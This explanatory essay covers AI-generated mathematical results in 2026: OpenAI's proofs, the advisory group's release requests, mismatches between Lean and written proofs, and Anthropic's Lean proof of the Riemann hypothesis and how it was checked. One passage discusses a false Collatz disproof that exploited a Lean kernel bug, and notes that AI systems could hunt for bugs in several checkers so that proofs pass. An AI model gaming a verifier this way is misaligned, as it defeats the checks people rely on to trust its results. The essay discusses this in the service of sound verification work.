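OpenAI approached several mathematicians in September about joining an advisory board. The mathematicians decided to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had both commented on the unit distance proof. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly.

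The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. It then makes requests for companies that continue. OpenAI met some of them:

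| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "An internal frontier model" |
| The prompts | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| A summary of the reasoning behind each result | Ten summaries |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | An average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
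| How the company chose the problems | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean checks of the main result in 22% of manuscripts |

The missing prompts matter because even a hint to look for a counterexample can make a result much easier to find, as with the unit distance conjecture. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out the kind of steering the Navier–Stokes agents received along the way, but the prompt could still have contained a useful hint.

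AGMAI also asked companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model had found the ideas independently. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and funding for workshops on the major results.

### Where the verifier comes in

FunSearch and AlphaProof used their verifiers throughout the search, but in OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 results, Lean was used only after the model had found a proof.

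In August and September, the proofs came before their Lean versions. The same happened in October, when OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed a day later.

The Navier–Stokes agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have used programs to check calculations or even parts of the proof. OpenAI does not mention any use of Lean at that stage. Unlike in the search for cap sets, the agents had no score that rose steadily as they came closer to a proof, so they and the people guiding them had to judge which unfinished ideas were promising.

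OpenAI's announcements do not explain how it trained the model, so a verifier may have played a large part in the training. OpenAI trained its 2025 olympiad model without formal verification tools, according to Sequoia Capital, but it may have trained the model behind the 2026 proofs differently.

Even when the check comes only at the end, a model that writes Lean can read the error messages and try again, and may repair a gap in the original argument. The Navier–Stokes proof also shows that formalising a proof can be much easier than finding one. OpenAI describes the model that found it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the Lean version in about a fifth of the time.

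It is therefore harder to explain these results as the work of a model that makes many guesses and an exact verifier that filters them. Lean's checks are a strong reason to believe the proofs it has checked, but OpenAI has published nothing showing that Lean helped the model find them.

### What the Unique Games Conjecture states

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was probably the most important October result for theoretical computer scientists. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which many conditions have to hold at once, in 2002.

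In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each condition links two variables, and for every value of one it allows exactly one value of the other. For example, let x, y and z each be 0, 1 or 2, and let counting wrap around so that 2 + 1 = 0. Take these three conditions:

- y = x + 1
- z = y + 1
- x = z + 1

The values x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2 satisfy all three. If the last condition becomes x = z + 2, going once around the loop adds 4 to x, which is the same as adding 1. It is then possible to satisfy two of the conditions, but not all three.

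A computer can easily check whether all the conditions in a unique game can hold at once. Choosing a value for a variable x forces the value of every variable connected to x, so the computer only has to try each value of x in turn. This method stops working if even 1% of the conditions have to fail, because it doesn't identify which ones, and following just one of them makes every value derived from it wrong.

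Khot conjectured that these almost solvable games are extremely hard. OpenAI's theorem covers any two small positive numbers ε and δ. With both set to 1%, it gives a fast procedure for turning a logical formula into a unique game. At least 99% of the game's conditions can hold at the same time if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, and at most 1% can otherwise.

Any fast method for telling these two kinds of game apart would therefore also decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. That is a standard NP-hard problem, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

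The variables in this example need at least 100 possible values. If each variable takes one of k values at random, each condition holds with probability 1/k, so some assignment always satisfies at least 1/k of the conditions. With only three values, no game could have a best score as low as 1%.

### What it implies for approximation

When finding the best answer is too slow, programmers often settle for one that is guaranteed to be close. The Unique Games Conjecture sets exact limits on how close a fast method can get.

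One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three lines. Max-Cut is a unique game with two values, in which each line requires its two ends to have different values. An algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s is guaranteed to cut, on average, at least about 87.8% of the maximum number of lines. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard.

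Another problem, vertex cover, is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one end chosen. A simple method is to keep finding a line with neither end chosen and choose both ends. Any valid answer must include at least one of those two points, so the method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard.

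The Goemans–Williamson algorithm uses a general technique called semidefinite programming. As Aaronson explains, the conjecture implies that for a range of problems, doing even slightly better than this technique is NP-hard. Researchers can therefore stop looking for better guarantees on these problems and work on special cases or different goals.

OpenAI's family of papers also proves the limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover without using the Unique Games Conjecture. These two consequences of the conjecture would still hold if its proof contained an error.

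### Moshkovitz's first reading

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had tried for many years to prove the conjecture. Aaronson, her husband, published the messages she sent him on the evening of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code here is a way of writing each value as a table of yes-or-no answers. The best-known example, the long code, lists the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. If the value can be 0, 1 or 2, there are eight such questions, including "Is it 0 or 2?" A noise test compares the answer to one question with the answer to a slightly altered question. The two usually agree in a genuine table, so a test that looks at only two entries can help expose a false table. Moshkovitz found that the new proof used a strange recursive construction instead of the long code or a known shorter alternative.

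She also found the paper nearly unreadable. It relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied, even though other theorems seemed to rule them out, and many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out exactly what the new test guaranteed, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

These are one expert's impressions from a single evening. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by a human. Moshkovitz's messages are still good evidence that the construction was new to a leading specialist. It is harder to tell whether the proof needed such a strange construction, and she still thinks a proof based on a more natural code may exist.

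Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own while rumours of OpenAI's proof spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). On September 11, people began messaging Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, about the rumours, suggesting that this was the time to share any results. The rumours make it harder to judge how far ahead of people the model was, because they changed what people published and when.

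### When the formal proof differs from the written one

The Unique Games proof has a Lean version, so the difficulty of reading the paper is not a reason to doubt the theorem. But the Lean check does not establish that the paper itself is correct. Bastounis and colleagues show why with a small example, in which they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof stated that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1.

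They asked the model to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean version. One lemma is about recovering a function from its rate of change in a fixed direction. The written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to control the first m derivatives of the recovered function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5.

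The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break the function into waves, and recovering the function can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about |k|. In the written proof, four extra derivatives limit each wave to about 1/|k|⁴ before recovery and 1/|k|³ after it. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies of size near K grows in proportion to K, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/K² over all positive whole numbers K, which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so its waves shrink like 1/|k|⁴ after recovery.

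Both methods give a finite total, and Lean accepted the main theorem with the weaker lemma. A mathematician who wants to use the stronger version elsewhere will have to check it separately. The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The bound in the Lean code includes an additional quantity, and its proof uses a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they want mathematicians to review it as they would any other proof. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This argument covers all possible texts, so it gives little idea of how often models mistranslate real papers.

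In November, Aaronson told readers not to use "a minor discrepancy between the Lean and informal proofs" to deny that AI was solving great open problems. He did not name Bastounis and colleagues, who also accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem.

Aaronson goes further and assumes that any proof OpenAI or Anthropic releases is correct unless there is information to the contrary. This assumption is less safe for the October manuscripts without a Lean version, which include the three retracted ones.

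The mismatches matter more to people trying to learn from the proofs, because they will mostly read the written versions. AGMAI suggested that companies publish data linking each written result to its formal counterpart. Readers could then see which lemmas Lean had checked and which they needed to check themselves.

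## The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Unlike OpenAI's proofs, whose written versions can differ from the Lean, it was released without a written version. Alpöge's reason, as reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), was that the versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

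### What the hypothesis says about primes

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining a lottery in which each whole number x above 1 has a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, 129 more than the actual 78,498. Up to a trillion, the prediction is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error up to n never gets much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million and a million when n is a trillion. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the number of primes up to n is close to n/ln n in percentage terms, but that result allows far larger errors.

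Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function is the product of 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) over all primes p, so it contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers and looked at its zeros, the points where it equals 0. Some are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. The first is near 1/2 + 14.13i. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in an eight-page memoir, which Claude cites in a paper of its own. He called it very probable but did not pursue a proof.

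Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes. If the zero's real part is a, the wave grows roughly like nᵃ. The zeros are symmetric about the line where a = 1/2, so any zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right, whose wave grows faster than √n. The count is therefore most regular if every zero is on the line. OpenAI's October release had already shown that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line, which limits the waves to about n^(7/8).

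Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

### Stepanov's method

Mathematicians long ago proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about equations in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. For example, the number of solutions to y² = x³ + x + 1 differs from p by at most 2√p. When p is 5, there are 8 solutions, and the difference of 3 is within the limit of about 4.5.

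Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such bounds. He constructed a polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated many times. The number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity, and the multiplicities of a polynomial's zeros add up to at most its degree. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and every solution has multiplicity 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. A higher multiplicity for the same degree gives a better bound.

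You can find out whether a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial, because a double zero is also a zero of the derivative. The method did not get past this step for the ordinary primes. Alpöge compares finding multiplicity in that case to differentiating whole numbers.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

OpenAI's October release included an argument that attracted little attention because another result in the release was stronger. Alpöge recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, and he developed his own proof from it.

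He also had a new and much simpler proof of the relative of the hypothesis, which he calls the toy setting. Let M be the total of some function over the numbers from 0 to q − 1. Adding up products of its values over k variables in two different ways gives an equation of the form

qN = Mᵏ + R,

where N is a weighted count of solutions and R is an error whose size is easy to limit. If qN and Mᵏ have opposite signs, they cannot cancel, so Mᵏ cannot be larger in size than R. This limits M.

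Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from the toy setting. They appear to be this argument about signs and Stepanov's use of multiplicity. He then led Claude to what he thought was the matching situation for the ordinary primes. The main dates in his account are:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 6 | The determinant in OpenAI's release, read as Stepanov's method |
| October 9 | A way to get high powers of a prime by differentiating functions on certain curves |
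| From October 19 | The argument about signs |
| October 20 | A switch to a weighted count of primes and their powers |
| November 16 | Proof of the generalised hypothesis |

The weighted count, called the von Mangoldt sum, counts each prime p and each of its powers as ln p. Up to 10, the powers of 2 are 2, 4 and 8, the powers of 3 are 3 and 9, and 5 and 7 appear once each, so the sum is 3 ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 7, or about 7.8. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the sum up to X staying within roughly √X of X.

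Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts to replace the missing derivative. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another form with a different kind of symmetry. One lift gave some multiplicity, and a chain of several gave more. Claude proposed using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would most astonish other mathematicians. He has little mastery of the automorphic forms that the longer chains require, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

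A person chose the problem, saw the connection with Stepanov and picked the setting, while Claude supplied the length of the chain and much of the technical argument. This all comes from one participant's account. Claude compiled the timeline after searching through the work, and Alpöge warned that he was partly paraphrasing summaries of mathematics he did not know well.

Torres reports that Quanta contrasted these months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, Persiflage (2026) wonders how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off a shelf, then withdrew the comparison in a footnote because it made him sound too passive.

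### The route of the argument

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas linked to the Lean code, divides the proof into three stages.

1. The chains of theta lifts give an upper limit on combinations of prime sums, after subtracting what the sums should be on average. The limit is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds at every x in very long windows, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000. There are such windows as far out as you like.
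2. Suppose a zero had a real part of 0.6. Its wave would eventually push the sum up to about x^0.6 somewhere in one of these windows, which the limit forbids. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line.
3. By symmetry there are none to the left either.

The second and third stages use familiar methods, and Lean's kernel has checked them separately with the limit as an assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which also needs Galois representations and other advanced tools from modern number theory. According to Torres, Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

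This partly explains the size of the code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Claude therefore relied on an enormous amount of human mathematics, though nobody had combined it in this way.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

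*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted on his blog, Xena, four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their test.

A formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a formal statement that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because a, b and c can all be 0.

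Longer statements are harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case, because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. In this statement, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no finite value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

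Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he compiled all 175,187 files without an error on the day of the release. Size is a practical obstacle to compiling. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the code until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

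Code can change what a familiar name refers to, so a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" might be about something trivial. To rule this out, the communities put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the file. Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the theorem and found only Lean's three standard ones, so the proof does not assume the hard part as an extra axiom.

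**Does it exploit a bug?** In July, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had shown that a proof could exploit a bug in Lean. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with the help of AI. Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a definition in a rarely used situation, which made it possible to prove anything. Nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language, also accepted the false proof. De Moura explains that the copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed.

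Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura drew the opposite conclusion, because fooling both programs had required two different bugs. A second checker makes an exploit harder, but AI systems are now good at finding bugs, and one looking for an exploit can search for a bug in each program.

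### Checkers with proofs of their own

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in proof checkers during 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by developing con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his close supervision. The proof interprets everything con-leche accepts as a statement about sets, so a contradiction in con-leche would mean a contradiction in set theory.

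The compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust, another programming language, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. De Moura notes that a bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes, and nanoda did so in 28 minutes. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not process one of the proof's definitions and returned no verdict, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. A fourth program, lean4lean, ran out of time on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the time limit.

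On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. By then, con-ron had also accepted the proof. Most of the programs worked from an exported copy that contained only the steps of the proof, so hidden code in the original files could not interfere with them.

The checking is somewhat circular, because Lean's kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and Claude wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof. But a hidden exploit would have had to get past several programs written by different authors in different languages, including one designed to rule out such exploits. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

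### Masullo's draft

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) called it "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had studied it for months, and it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing it.

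About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo acknowledges that it has a number of problems and is far from ready. The AI reports alone would not have been conclusive. Persiflage doubts that the draft will work, but says ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof no longer has to start from someone's understanding and that Alpöge was not claiming credit in the traditional way. This argument depends heavily on the verifier, which certified Alpöge's proof in about a day even though nobody fully understood it. Months of expert reading, by comparison, had not settled whether Masullo's argument was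 correct.

### What forecasters expected

Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis before. It failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had led to a new result on a related problem. According to *Scientific American*'s "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem", the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

Just before the proof came out, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution in 2035. As recently as July, its forecast had been the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus forecasters don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still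 several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

### Making the proof readable

Only one of the original 175,187 files contained comments. Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but this removed at most about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a complete rewrite of the proof in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the readable one has about 300,000, including explanations and a guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann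 Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five theorems as the original and passed six checkers. This makes a hidden exploit in the original less likely, since the exploit would have had to survive the rewrite.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide to the argument with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page second draft, from November 22, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The guide explains how the proof ends, but most of the hard part is still only in Lean. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that, as of November 25, there was no complete human explanation and the Clay Mathematics Institute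 had not yet recognized the proof.

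## How new the results are: the cases compared

The eight cases range from olympiad problems, whose setters already had the answers, to the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

| Case | Verifier | Model trained on its verdicts? | What people supplied | Prior art | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, cap sets | Program that counts points | No | All the code except one function | 496-point set; related Hill cap | 512-point set, slightly better growth constant |
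| AlphaEvolve, 4×4 matrices | Exact arithmetic | No | A simple optimiser and its scoring | 49 multiplications; fewer in other settings | 48 multiplications that work on blocks |
| AlphaEvolve, scheduling | Simulator | No | The existing rule and the simulator | Google's own rule | A better rule for Google's data centres |
| AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | Lean | Yes | Practice problems, first proofs, Lean translations | All the answers | No new theorem |
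| 2025 olympiad golds | None during the contest | Not disclosed | Google: solutions and hints; OpenAI: not disclosed | All the answers | No new theorem |
| Erdős problems | Lean for some, human readers for others | Mostly not disclosed | The questions, literature searches | Many of the solutions | Small results; the unit distance disproof |
| OpenAI's 2026 proofs | Lean for some, after the search | Not disclosed | The questions; guidance on Navier–Stokes | Many ingredients | Answers to several famous questions |
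| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | Not disclosed | The question and the overall approach | Stepanov's method; much modern number theory | The proof |

The olympiad solutions added nothing to human knowledge. The early constructions improved numerical results, such as the size of a cap set, within a framework that people had written. The 2026 proofs settled famous questions, and some use methods that were new to specialists, such as the polynomial packing behind the 9/4 bound and the strange code in the Unique Games proof.

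These cases can't show whether training a model with feedback from a verifier makes it more original. AlphaProof is the only system here whose developers describe such training, and its olympiad proofs contained no new theorem. The companies whose models produced the most original results have disclosed less than the others about how they trained them.

Prior art is also hard to establish. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were well known, and that OpenAI's papers neglect this. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite volunteers to improve the papers and their incomplete citations. Some ideas that now look new may then turn out to have earlier sources, as happened with several of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems.

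### Do the systems only recombine published ideas?

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) argues that current models recombine moves they have learned and search among the combinations. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve fit this description well, because people specified in advance what kind of object to look for.

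Gangloff contrasts such searches with the work of Évariste Galois. By 1824, Niels Abel had shown that no general formula using roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations can still be solved using roots, but no list of examples could explain which ones. Galois associated each equation with a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions, and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved this way. In Gangloff's view, more computing lets a model search known kinds of object more thoroughly, but it will never let the model create a new kind, as Galois did.

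By this standard, most human mathematics is recombination too. Gangloff accepts that every new definition is built from older ones, but suggests that a new concept can be recognised because it tends to be short and lets people prove things that nobody could prove before. A counterexample is usually long and useful only for the problem it answers. The polynomial packing trick comes closest to meeting this test, since it can be explained in a few steps and other researchers extended it within weeks. It still falls short because Gangloff is asking for a new kind of object, and the trick is a better technique for an old problem.

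Part of Gangloff's evidence in August 2026 was that nearly all notable results from autonomous AI systems were examples or counterexamples. A few days earlier, Gowers (2026) had written in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models could also find proofs of difficult statements, and the autumn's results support that claim. The lower bound on matrix multiplication applies to every possible algorithm, and the Riemann hypothesis applies to every nontrivial zero of the zeta function. Proving a statement about every case is still easier to reconcile with recombination than inventing group theory would be. Gangloff calls the argument a bet that will be lost if a system proposes a new category of object that later proves valuable.

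The Riemann proof suggests that recombination can go further than experts expected. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. In October, Tao said that the problem was still beyond AI's reach and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later and, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, needed no new type of mathematics.

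### Does the credit belong to computing power?

Zador compares the Riemann proof to the brute-force search that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. A model trained on the literature of every field can search more widely than a person who has spent a career in one field.

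To test this idea, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The five were the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and proofs of three theorems that people had proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador is not a mathematician, and the sorting relied partly on file names. The breadth may also be exaggerated, because most of the Riemann code builds established theories that Lean's library lacked.

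The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker for the search itself. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, would have examined that many positions in 11 minutes. If each step of a proof had only ten plausible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ arguments of a hundred steps, so the agents could have tried only a tiny fraction of them. They must have been good at choosing which ideas to pursue. Gangloff reports that Gowers thinks models are better than any mathematician at searching broadly but still worse at judging what to discard.

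Some of the credit belongs to computing power, especially for Navier–Stokes, where thousands of agents worked at once. Some also belongs to the mathematicians who, as Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, spent centuries building and rebuilding the theories that models learn from. But how credit is divided does not affect whether a result was already in the human record.

### How many attempts failed?

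Davis complained that DeepMind had left out AlphaEvolve's failures, and Tao thinks the same bias affects much of the public evidence about AI and mathematics. Announcements often leave out the number of attempts and whether the problem was close to something already published.

Tao singles out First Proof, an independent test, as a better source of evidence. Mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. In the second batch, experts refereed answers from four AI systems that used models publicly available on May 28, 2026. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

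Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, seven successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The figure also combines the best results of four systems, so each system may have solved fewer than seven.

Known success rates on open problems are much lower. Aletheia produced four new full or partial solutions in 700 attempts, or 0.6%. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of its Erdős problems and 9% of its conjectures about integer sequences, and OpenAI's October results suggest a rate of roughly 9%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the problems differ in difficulty and some were stated wrongly or ambiguously. One reason they are lower than First Proof's 70% is probably that every First Proof problem had a solution that a person could find.

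Unpublished failures make it hard to predict whether a model will solve the next problem. But a verified proof is still valid, and one new theorem is enough to show that a system can go beyond what humans have already proved. Generations of mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians don't usually publish their failures either.

### What is a proof worth if nobody understands it?

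The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping its main ideas, but AI systems can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

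De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, extend this argument to the Riemann hypothesis. They value proofs partly because anyone can, in principle, check them without trusting anyone else. Nobody can check 17 million lines of code by reading them. People can run the checkers themselves, but then they have to trust the software.

How well people understand the new proofs varies widely. On November 20, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three results in order of how far people had digested them, starting with the best understood:

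1. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance, wrote a readable proof that a fluid with no viscosity can break down without an outside force.
2. Alpöge and Buckmaster, again using AI heavily, proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which OpenAI's September proof had left open. The paper is technically readable, and its strategy is one that experts expected. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact solution. The authors still need to write this up properly.
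3. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. Tao expected digesting it to take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

All three have Lean versions, so a proof that people hardly understand can pass the same check as one they understand well. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept and absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two. Tao thinks the last stage is the most valuable and the hardest for AI tools to speed up. Better AI writing may not help readers understand a proof, because a smooth explanation can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, leaving readers unsure where to slow down.

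Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Nguyen's examples include computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The comparison is only partly convincing, because specialists wrote and understood the separate parts of the classification, while most of the hard part of the Riemann proof still has no human explanation.

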